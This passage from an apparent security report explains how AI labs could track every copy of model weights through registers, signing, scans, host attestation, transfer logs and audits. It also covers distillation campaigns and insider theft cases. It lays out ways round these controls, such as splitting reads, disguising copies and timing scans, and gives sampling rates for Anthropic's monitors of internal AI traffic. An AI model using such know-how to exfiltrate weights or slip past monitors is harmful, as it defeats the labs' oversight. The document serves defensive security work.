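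### How close a second run comes

Researchers have tested how much a model depends on chance by repeating its training with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more versions of each of five small Pythia models, with up to 410 million parameters. Apart from a few outliers, the versions developed in very similar ways.

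Models trained from the same recipe can get similar test scores but behave very differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the same data and changing only the random seed. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary examples. On a trickier kind, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor, their scores ranged from 0% to 66%. BERT is small by today's standards, and larger models may vary less. Still, a thief who repeats a stolen recipe can expect to reproduce the original's main abilities but not all of its behaviour, and any safety tests done on the original would need repeating on the copy.

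A few developers publish the entire recipe. For OLMo 3, the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and settings as well as the checkpoints. Its largest version has 32 billion parameters, and the institute put the cost at $2.75 million, based on 56 days with 1,024 accelerators at $2 an hour each. An outsider with that budget could attempt to reproduce the model from the published materials.

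Marin, an open project led from Stanford, gives more direct evidence that a developer can match a model's capabilities without its original recipe. In 2025, Marin's 8-billion-parameter model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on 14 of 19 standard benchmarks. Meta had published the Llama model's weights and a long technical report, but not its training data. Both models were well behind the frontier by then, so the result doesn't show that an open project could match a leading lab's newest model.

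### What a second run would cost

Matching an old model gets cheaper every year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a roughly threefold fall each year. At that rate, if the price of computing stays the same, matching the performance of a $100 million run would cost about $33 million a year later and $11 million after two years.

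The rate is uncertain. The original study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), gives a range of about 5 to 14 months for each halving. Over two years, the $100 million would fall to $30 million at the slow end and to under $4 million at the fast end. In one small example, OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and in January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported matching its benchmark score for $73. That is a 2.5-fold fall each year, which fits the middle of the range, though cheaper hardware accounts for part of it.

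The $11 million covers one successful run and excludes data and failed experiments. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training of its V3 model, a figure it said excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. That hardware served many projects, so the larger figure isn't the price of V3 alone, but somebody starting from nothing would face costs much closer to it than to $5.6 million. A thief with the lab's data and logs could avoid many of those costs.

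It also leaves out access to accelerators. At $2 an hour, $11 million buys about 5.5 million accelerator-hours, or 2,600 accelerators for 90 days. A lone insider who leaves with a recipe would struggle to rent that many without investors and a plausible company. Using the lab's own cluster would be free, but colleagues would notice a job of that size. RAND says more generally that stolen insights are valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to use them, although a thief without those could sell the insights to someone who has them.

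A lab's leaders, by contrast, already have the data, staff and machines, and they can approve a large training run and decide who hears about it. They could train an unregistered model without touching any registered weights. Controls on copying are a much weaker obstacle to them than records of what the accelerators are doing.

RAND considers some insights more strategically valuable than any single model because a better training method can improve every model a thief builds afterwards. A stolen model works immediately but gradually falls behind.

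### Fewer experts and better free models

A recipe always has gaps, and until recently a thief needed experienced researchers to fill them. AI coding agents are starting to do some of that work, and can already write training code, run experiments and compare the results.

As these agents get better at choosing experiments, unwritten knowledge will probably become a weaker barrier. A group with part of a recipe could have a model search for the rest. But the group would still need 130 TB of filtered text and the skills to keep thousands of accelerators running for three months. Better agents therefore help a well-funded company or a lab's leadership more than a single employee who copies files onto a memory stick.

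A stolen recipe loses value as downloadable models improve. The best downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, and nobody has much reason to spend $11 million matching a two-year-old model when a far better one is free. The recipes most worth guarding are those for unreleased models and for particular abilities that downloadable models lack. A lab could review its recipe entries every few months and move the ones that outsiders have overtaken to a lower tier.

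### Distillation

Distillation needs neither a model's weights nor its recipe, only its outputs. The existing model is known as the teacher and the new one as the student. In the original form of the method, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Suppose the text so far is "The patient has a high", and the two models give these probabilities:

| Next word | Teacher | Student |
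|---|---|---|
| fever | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| temperature | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| pulse | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Training adjusts the student to reduce the loss

L = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and qᵢ is the student's. Here the loss is about 0.89, and it reaches its minimum of about 0.80 when the two columns are the same. Ordinary text would show the student only the one word that came next. The teacher's probabilities also show how plausible the alternatives were, so the student learns more from each example.

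A customer usually sees only the teacher's finished answers, but can still distill the teacher by collecting many questions and answers and fine-tuning the student on them as if experts had written them. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student can learn to imitate that too.

Labs use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models by training a student model on a teacher model's answers. Tests on weights can't link the student to its teacher, so the register should have a separate field for teachers beside the one for parents. An untested student should start in its teacher's tier. The lab should also list the stored answers, which are part of the recipe for the student. At 1,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would take up about 64 GB, which is small enough to steal easily.

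In February 2026, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese labs. According to Lawfare, the exchanges came through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google reported an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries. Anthropic's figures work out to an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user could easily reach. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax among the firms that OpenAI and Anthropic accused.

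In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which again names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It accuses the six of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share, used intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, and ran software that switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

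The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, and call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, the short gap between open and closed models is partly due to access to the closed ones, and might widen if labs could prevent distillation.

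The figures alone don't establish that distillation is the core. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that amount. Post-training needs far less data, so a few billion well-chosen tokens could make a large difference, but the student model still needs an expensive pre-training run or a downloadable base model. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser took a more modest view in April, concluding that distilled models do not replicate the originals' full capabilities.

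Some details in the agencies' warning are also puzzling. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight came out after DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not come out until that September. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain some of the newer models on the list, but not how it could have used Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. The main accusation is still plausible, since several companies had independently reported such campaigns.

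The agencies recommend watching for unusual use, subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing information between companies. These measures target outsiders. An employee with unrestricted access to an internal model doesn't need fraudulent accounts, and may be able to save the model's full output probabilities as well as its text. A lab should log and limit large batches of internal queries, and treat any saved batch of outputs from a tier 1 model as sensitive data with its own custodian.

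### Two cases of stolen know-how

The best-documented theft of this kind involved the systems that train models. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer, working on the software that runs its AI data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) accuses him of uploading more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that coordinates thousands of chips, and a custom network card. None of the seven categories of trade secrets in the case were model weights.

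Google restricted these files to staff who needed them, including Ding, and logged transfers from its network. Ding copied text from the files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. A search for the original files' hashes would have missed the PDFs because each one was a new file.

Google first noticed an upload in December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier uploads or the company he had founded in China. Later that month, after he had resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as that company's chief executive. Its staff then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. They also discovered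 that a colleague had been scanning his badge at the office while he was abroad.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he stole more than 2,000 pages and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. His lawyers argued that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

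Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because there was too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The theft convictions stood. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), but it went unnoticed for more than a year at a company with a large security team.

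Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, over files connected with its Grok models. The company alleged that he took them in July, shortly after he accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI stock. According to its complaint, he admitted at a meeting on 14 August that he had taken files and tried to cover his tracks, and xAI later found material he had not disclosed on his devices. These are one side's claims in a civil case, but if they are accurate, Li's first account was incomplete, as Ding's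 was.

In both cases the company had to work out afterwards what had been taken. A register of recipe parts would not have stopped either engineer from copying files he was allowed to read. But a lab that records which compartments each person has used can search the logs for files from those compartments when someone resigns, before their last day, and look for copied text as well as matching hashes. The same record shows what the person may remember, which a search of their laptop cannot reveal.

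## Building the register and checking it against the machines

A lab that starts its register only when somebody resigns has to reconstruct months of copying from old logs. It is easier to have software write each entry as it saves the files, and then check the entries against the machines. The work goes in this order:

1. The storage system accepts weights only from software that has registered them.
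2. That software signs the files and records the model's parents.
3. A scanner searches storage for other files that look like weights.
4. The security team compares the register with what running hosts report.
5. It compares both with the logs of transfers.
6. Somebody investigates every mismatch.

### Registering a model as it is saved

The researcher whose unregistered experiment ended up in item 0426 skipped the registration form because her test would take only two days. She could not have skipped it if her training software had requested an item number before saving and the storage system had rejected large files without one. Registration has to take seconds, or researchers will look for a way round it. The software can automatically record which model it loaded, where it is saving the result and whose account is running the job, so she would only need to add a purpose. It could also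 schedule deletion by default after, say, 30 days.

On clusters that hold weights, the lab could allow only approved programs to write files above a certain size, such as 1 GB. This is safer than a rule based on file names, because the storage system can't always distinguish weights from other data, and a name-based rule would fail as soon as someone renamed a file. The lab would also need a separate route for large datasets, and a daily limit for each account to stop people from splitting a model into small pieces.

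This system does not cover employees' laptops. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the European code requires signatories to prevent unauthorised copying of parameters to unmanaged devices. Anthropic allows only approved, company-managed devices to log in to systems containing weights.

Access requests can supply some of the register's fields. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that an employee who needs weights must give a reason, get a colleague's approval and use a physical security key, and that the permission expires automatically. The lab can enter the reason and the approver's name in the register for any copy the employee makes. But a copy doesn't disappear when the permission expires, so it needs its own deletion date.

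### Signing the files

To sign a model, a program hashes every file, lists the hashes and uses a secret key to compute a signature for the list. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, hash the files again and compare the hashes with the list. If one weight has changed, the hashes won't match, and nobody can produce a valid signature for a new list without the secret key.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for signing models of any format or size. Users can sign with their own keys or through Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to a login identity. Sigstore's public service also records signatures in a public log. A frontier lab would probably run Sigstore privately, because a public list of Run 12's checkpoints would show competitors how fast the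 run was going.

Signing is quick enough for checkpoints. A program that hashes 2 GB per second would take 17 minutes on a 2 TB model. If the model is stored as 40 equal files, 40 machines hashing one file each would finish in 25 seconds.

A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the key's holder signed. OpenSSF points out that one team often trains a model and another deploys it, and the second team can use the signature to check that nobody altered the model in between. This protects against tampering but not theft, because a stolen copy has the same valid signature as the original. Signing is still useful against insiders, because once a lab signs every model it saves, any unsigned weights on its machines need an explanation. This includes a registered model that somebody has rearranged to change its hash.

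A lab can also sign the information about a model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), covers this. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed records of each checkpoint's data sources, settings and test results. However, a signature shows who made a statement, not whether it is true. If the colleague who made 0426 had signed its entry, the list of parents would still have been incomplete.

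### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a list of a program's components, which companies use to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on such lists for AI systems, to supplement the ordinary software list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* describes seven groups of information, including one that covers the identity of each model in the system and how its developer produced the weights. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the guidance also covers model lineage and the origin of datasets. SecurityWeek reports that none of it is mandatory.

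One bill of materials can describe every copy of a system. The same bill could cover all 10,000 hosts that serve item 0431, and it would also match a stolen copy. A lab could use the G7 format to describe the model in each entry, but it would have to add the locations, custodians and dates.

Each kind of record answers a different question:

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
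| Signature | Who signed these exact files | How many copies exist |
| Bill of materials | What the supplier says is in the system | Whether the supplier is right, or where the copies are |
| Attestation | What software one host is running | Anything about hosts that do not report |
| Transfer log | That data moved along a monitored route | Movements along any other route |

### Scanning storage

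The scanner looks for weights that bypassed registration. It can recognise many of them even if someone has renamed the file, because a GGUF file begins with the letters "GGUF" and a safetensors file begins with a list of its weight blocks. For other large files, the scanner can test how much a sample compresses. Ordinary 16-bit weights typically shrink by about 30% because many of them are similar in magnitude, while encrypted data hardly shrinks. The scanner can't identify what an encrypted file contains, so the team should investigate any large one that has no entry in the register.

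Reading only the start of each file saves a lot of time. If a lab has 100 million files and reads 1 MB of each, it reads 100 TB, which takes 17 minutes at 100 GB per second. Reading everything in a 240 PB store, the size of the one Meta used for Llama 3, would take 28 days at that speed. But someone could hide a model in a file that begins with a few minutes of video, so the scanner should also read some blocks from random positions.

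The scan has to include backups, container images, crash dumps and the areas where storage systems hold deleted files. When it finds weights, it compares them first with the hashes in the register, then with the register's weight fingerprints.

### Comparing the register with running hosts

A host's attestation normally covers only its software. To learn which model the host is running, the lab can have the serving program hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in the signed report. Suppose the register lists 10,000 hosts for item 0431, and 9,988 report the right hash, nine are switched off for repair, two report an older version and one doesn't report at all. The two older versions are probably due to a failed update. The host that doesn't report deserves more attention, because it may hold the model without the protection that attestation is meant to confirm.

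Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodically checking that the models a lab serves match their reference hashes. They note that this is much harder during training, when the weights change too often to have a fixed hash. For a live reinforcement learning run, the lab has to rely on its list of machines that may receive the weights.

Anthropic has built a prototype that checks outputs as well. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the prototype runs on the company's production service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which has so far revealed one extremely rare and harmless fault. Anthropic's *Previous goals* says the prototype is meant to detect attackers who modify a model after training. It could reveal that someone had replaced the model behind a service, but not that someone had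 made an extra copy, because a copy on a disk produces no outputs.

### Stocks and flows

Scans and host reports count the copies that exist at one moment, while transfer logs record the copies that staff and software make, move and delete over time. A lab can use each to check the other, much as an accountant compares a cash count with the receipts.

Suppose the lab counts 1,200 stored copies on Sunday. During the week it logs 90 new copies and 70 deletions, so it expects 1,220 the next Sunday. If it finds 1,221, either somebody made a copy without a log entry or a deletion failed. If it finds 1,220, an unlogged copy and an unlogged deletion may have cancelled out, so the lab should compare individual entries as well as totals.

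An insider could also make a copy on Tuesday, move it to a portable drive and delete it from the cluster on Wednesday. The stock counts on the Sundays before and after would both be correct, so only the flow records could reveal the copy. A copy made before the lab began logging would be missing from those records, and only a stock count could find it.

Large reads are the most useful flow to check. When a host reads all 2 TB of item 0398, the data should end up in a registered file or in the memory of a host that is allowed to run it. A careful insider might read one of the model's 40 files each day to avoid attention, so the team should track which parts of each model every account has read over several months.

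These logs have to be complete, because stealing a model can take just one transfer. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's automated monitors check its internal AI traffic for misbehaviour at different rates. They check all traffic from some common types of agent, 0.2% of other traffic in which models use tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. A 0.2% sample may be enough to detect something that happens thousands of times, but it has only a 1 in 500 chance of including a single event.

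### Limits on outbound data

Weights are large, so a lab can slow their removal by limiting how fast data leaves its network. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits in May 2025. It expected eventually to set them low enough that an attacker who had broken into much of its network would still struggle to remove a model before somebody noticed. To set the limits, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which a lab needs to know when building a register.

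The time needed is the file's size divided by the speed. Anthropic doesn't publish its limits, but at a steady 1 MB per second the removal times would be:

| Item | Size | Time to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Run 12's full training state | 14 TB | 162 days |
| 0398, the released assistant | 2 TB | 23 days |
| 0417, the 4-bit assistant | 0.56 TB | 6.5 days |
| 16 million saved answers for distillation | 64 GB | 18 hours |
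| 0411, the contract adapter | 8 GB | 2.2 hours |
| Training code | 2 MB | 2 seconds |

The protection is proportional to file size, so every improvement in quantization weakens it. It is practically useless for a recipe's code and settings, which are no larger than ordinary email attachments.

A serving fleet has to send more than a total of 1 MB per second to answer users. If each of the 10,000 hosts produces 5,000 tokens per second at four bytes per token, each host sends 20 KB per second and the fleet sends 200 MB per second. If the lab limits each host to 40 KB per second, a thief using the spare half of one host's allowance would need 579 days to remove the 1 TB item 0431. A thief who controlled 1,000 hosts and sent a different thousandth of the model from each would need 14 hours. The lab therefore has to look for unusual totals across the fleet as well as limit each host.

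The lab also has to exempt some transfers from the network limit, such as the delivery of a new release to a cloud partner. An insider who can add a destination to the exemption list can avoid the limit, so a second person must approve each addition. A network limit also can't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

### Estimating how many copies the scans missed

A scan finds copies but doesn't show how many it missed. A lab can estimate that number with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A lab can do the same with two independent sweeps of its storage by checking how many of the copies found in the first turn up in the second.

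Suppose the first sweep finds 400 copies and the second finds 350, with 280 in common. The second sweep found 280 of the first sweep's 400 copies, or 70%. If it found the same share of all copies, the total is 350 ÷ 0.7 = 500. In general, the estimate is:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by the two sweeps and m is the number found by both. Together the sweeps found 400 + 350 − 280 = 470 different copies, so they missed about 30. Allowing for chance, the 95% range is roughly 15 to 45.

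The method assumes that:

- the sweeps are independent, so finding a copy in one doesn't make finding it in the other more likely;
- within each sweep, every copy is equally likely to be found;
- nobody adds, moves or deletes copies between the sweeps;
- the team correctly recognises when both sweeps have found the same copy.

Some copies are always harder to find than others, even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose there are really 500 copies. Each sweep has a 95% chance of finding any one of 300 ordinary copies, but only a 30% chance for each of the other 200, which are in crash dumps and old backups. On average, each sweep would find 345 copies, and about 289 of those would be found by both. Together the sweeps would find 401 copies, and the formula would estimate a total of 412. The lab would think it had missed 11 copies when it had missed 99.

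Someone hiding a copy can break all four assumptions. If an insider keeps 20 copies on unplugged drives, neither sweep can find them, so the estimate stays at 500. An insider who knows the schedule could also move a copy somewhere the scanner has already checked. The lab can reduce these problems by having different teams run the sweeps with different methods, such as searching files in one and tracing network reads in the other. Even then, the result estimates how many copies went unrecorded through carelessness, and it may not include copies that were deliberately hidden.

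A lab could also test its sweep by hiding 50 harmless decoy models in its storage, much as Banerjee and Aarne suggest adding known bad samples to training data to see whether the filters catch them. If the sweep finds 45, it probably finds about 90% of copies hidden in similar ways. The best people to hide the decoys are outsiders trying to beat the sweep. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

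### Checking places at random

A lab may have too many drives, folders and backups to examine each one closely. If one location in 1,000 holds an undeclared copy, each random check has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing. The chance that n checks all find nothing is 0.999ⁿ, so the lab needs 2,995 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one undeclared copy.

The number grows quickly as hidden copies become rarer. With a million locations, the lab would need:

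| Locations with an undeclared copy | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 100 | About 29,500 |
| 10 | About 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

The chance that a random sample finds a single copy equals the share of locations checked. A small sample can therefore show that staff often forget to register models, but it is very unlikely to find one stolen copy.

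These figures assume that a check always recognises a copy. If it does so only 80% of the time, the first case takes 3,744 checks, and in the last case checking every location once gives only an 80% chance of finding the copy. The figures also assume that the hidden copy is in a location on the lab's list and stays there. An insider can invalidate them by using an unlisted drive, disguising the file or learning which locations will be checked next. The person who chooses the sample should therefore do so at the last moment and have no access to weights.

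### Investigating the mismatches

Most mismatches will have dull causes. These are the likeliest:

| Failure | How it shows | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Stale entry | The register lists a copy, but the location is empty | Find out whether somebody deleted the copy or moved it |
| Orphaned experiment | The scan finds weights with no entry, or whose custodian has left | Compare their fingerprint with known items, then find an owner |
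| Renamed file | A known hash appears under a new name or in an unexpected place | Ask whoever renamed or moved it for the reason |
| Emergency exception | Models appear without item numbers, or a log has a gap | Find out who allowed the exception and whether it has ended |

If the register lists a copy that is no longer on the cluster, the team should keep the entry open until it finds evidence that the copy was deleted, because the copy may now be on somebody's drive.

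Emergency exceptions are the most dangerous because they can also turn off the records that would reveal them. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's human feedback contractors used its models without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* puts the total at about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of requests that the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached the reviewers. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had, it found no evidence of worrying misuse. The incident did not involve model weights, but an engineer who turns off registration to rescue a failing training run could easily create the same kind of gap.

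The software that grants an exception should record it in a log that the exception can't turn off, and end the exception automatically after a few hours or days. In its 2025 account of its security controls, Anthropic said it was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses.

### When the administrator or the chief executive is the insider

The register's administrator could conceal an unauthorized copy more effectively by registering it than by hiding it. The entry might describe it as an evaluation copy on research cluster C and name a plausible custodian. The next scan would then find the file at its registered location.

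Separation of duties makes this harder by dividing the work so that nobody can complete a theft and conceal it alone. For a register, the lab could divide it like this:

- the people who can copy weights can't edit the register;
- the register's administrator can't read weights or approve new entries;
- a separate team runs the scans and chooses the random samples;
- somebody outside all three groups decides when to close a mismatch.

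The administrator must also be unable to change old entries without being noticed. One way to reveal changes is to include in each entry the hash of the one before it. If the administrator alters entry 500 of 10,000, every later hash changes. But the administrator could recalculate those 9,500 hashes in well under a second, so this works only if someone else holds a recent hash. The lab could send the latest hash, which takes up 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the models, to an outside auditor every hour. The auditor could then detect a change to any entry more than an hour old.

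Banerjee and Aarne also recommend write-once storage. They warn that many such measures slow people down enough to discourage companies from adopting them. None of these measures reveals a copy that nobody logged.

A chief executive is harder to constrain. Separation of duties forces a thief to find accomplices, but an executive can appoint the people involved and give them orders. She could describe the copy as a confidential project, tell the second approver to sign and tell the security team to skip one cluster in its scans. Each employee might believe the request was legitimate. The lab therefore needs some records and people that the executive doesn't control. For example, it could require the security team to report every exclusion from the scans directly to the board and an outside auditor.

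### What outside auditors could establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of frontier developers. The levels apply to claims about safety and security in general. For a register, they would mean roughly this:

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What auditors could examine | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The lab's description of its register | Undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment |
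| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, computing records and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, and secret training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, detailed logs and continuous monitoring | Collusion, or monitoring that someone has compromised |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

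They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

AAL-2 would improve on a lab checking its own register, and it should catch neglected entries and rules that staff ignore. But it assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors. A dishonest chief executive would deceive them, and could probably arrange for the samples to be unrepresentative too. AAL-3 is the lowest level that seriously addresses this case. Auditors could examine any system, and someone other than the company would have to pay them.

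Outside access would also help with information that labs have good reason to keep from the public. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on weights but redacts its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. An auditor could read the caveats and test the controls. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support such access.

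Even at AAL-3, much of the evidence would come from records of how the lab used its accelerators. These could reveal a large secret training run, but not the copying of a finished model, which requires no accelerators. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues would add rewards for whistleblowers who report theft or unexplained computing. If a chief executive ordered a copy, the engineer who had to make it might be the only person able to report it.

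## Whether an inventory could ever be complete

Suppose the lab has finished every check on item 0398, the released assistant. The register lists 16 stored copies, and the scans found exactly those 16. But a seventeenth copy is on a storage array that the lab bought two years ago for a since-abandoned project and never connected to the scanner. An eighteenth is on a drive in a former employee's flat. The inventory is complete for the systems the lab has enrolled in its register, but it misses one copy on the systems the lab owns and two overall.

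A lab can get close to a complete count of the copies on enrolled systems. If storage rejects unregistered files, and scans, host reports and logs all match, those machines are unlikely to hold an uncounted copy. But this is the least useful kind of completeness, because a careful insider would put the copy somewhere else.

To cover everything it owns, the lab has to list its machines before its models. It can check that list against the purchase records its accounts department keeps separately. If the lab bought 12,400 drives and can find only 12,388, it knows that 12 are missing, even if it doesn't know what was on them. Machines that belong to cloud companies, customers and evaluators are harder to check, because the lab usually has to accept somebody else's count.

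### The argument about the rest of the world

There is a simple argument that no lab could establish a complete count for the whole world:

1. Copying a model leaves the original unchanged.
2. A copy can exist without giving the lab any sign of its existence.
3. There is no fixed total, so an extra copy in one place doesn't cause a shortage in another.
4. The lab can't search every place where a copy could be.

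If all four are true, the lab's own machines could look the same whether or not somebody has an extra copy, so counting the copies on them can't show that there are none elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors are better placed, because if 100 kilograms of plutonium enter a plant and they can measure only 92, the shortfall is evidence of a loss.

According to SecurityWeek, skilled attackers can take weights without altering the file or alerting anyone. However, copying may leave other traces. The storage system may log the read, the network has to carry 2 TB, and the copy takes up space on a drive. If the lab had logged every read since the weights were created, it could list every copy made from storage, but it would need evidence that the logs were complete. An administrator might have switched off logging for an hour, or someone might have read the weights from accelerator memory, which doesn't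 involve the storage system.

A copy on an unplugged drive gives no sign that it exists, but a copy in use might. People recognised Mistral's leaked model from its answers within days, though only because the leaker had posted it for anyone to try. A thief who ran a stolen model for a small team would attract much less attention.

Governments could try to track AI chips instead. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to hunting for secret data centres, partly because the chips come through a narrow supply chain. But they are mainly concerned with large training runs, and they give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium amount of computing, while one copy of item 0431, the 8-bit version for customers, runs on eight chips.

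A lab has a fixed number of drives and accelerators, so it can notice when one is missing. It can't notice an extra copy of a file in the same way, because there is no fixed total to check against. Counting hardware is the most promising way to weaken the argument, and the hardware proposals below depend on it. No similar check helps with the fourth premise, because a lab can't search its former employees' homes, let alone a foreign government's computers.

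I think the argument succeeds, but it rules out only proof. A lab can still have good evidence that no copy has escaped.

 

Suppose the lab puts the chance of an escape at 5%, and its checks would reveal one escape in five. If the checks find nothing, the chance falls only slightly:

0.05 × 0.8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95) ≈ 4%

If the checks would reveal nine escapes in ten, the same clean result lowers the chance that a copy has escaped to about 0.5%. These percentages are invented, but the difference between them is realistic. A count of stored copies provides little evidence about escapes because it covers only the lab's own machines. Good records of what left those machines can provide much more.

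### Keeping every copy in a few places

The best reply to the argument is that if the lab creates every copy inside a closed site and no weights ever leave, there are no copies outside. The lab then has to watch only the exits rather than search the world.

RAND (2024) recommends this approach, advising labs to keep all copies of their weights on a limited number of access-controlled, monitored systems. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies. They point out that weights suit this treatment better than most secrets because the files are large and most people who use a model don't need to read its weights freely. An evaluator, for example, can send prompts through an interface that returns only answers.

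Scher and Thiergart reach a similar view about agreements between countries. They think it is difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model, and suggest keeping the weights inside a data centre with strong security and closely monitoring that data centre. They warn that most of the methods they describe need years of research.

This approach works only if no weights have slipped out unnoticed on any day since they first existed. Suppose each site has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of an escape that nobody notices. Over three years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁹⁵, or about 10%. With 20 such sites, it is about 89%. The daily risk is a guess, and the risks at different sites are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows why the number of sites matters so much.

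Confinement also conflicts with selling access to a model. The imaginary lab serves item 0431 from 10,000 hosts, some of them at cloud companies. RAND's researchers acknowledge that the need for constant online service limits how far a lab can isolate a model. The lab could still confine everything that customers don't use, including the training checkpoints, the helpful-only version and the 16-bit master files. Those are among the items a thief would most want, and few need to be in more than two or three places.

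For some models, it is already too late. RAND's researchers know of one frontier model, and perhaps a second, that leaked beyond recall.

### Secure weight modules

The number of hosts would matter much less if a host could run a model without anyone being able to read its weights. A proposed device called the secure weight module is meant to make this possible by storing a model's weights and doing all of the model's calculations inside a tamper-resistant case. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it eighth in importance among AI security priorities.

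Confidential computing has a similar aim, but it relies on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. A secure weight module would have no operating system or drivers, and would accept only a few commands. In outline, it would work like this:

1. The module sends the lab's key server a signed statement that it is genuine and correctly configured.
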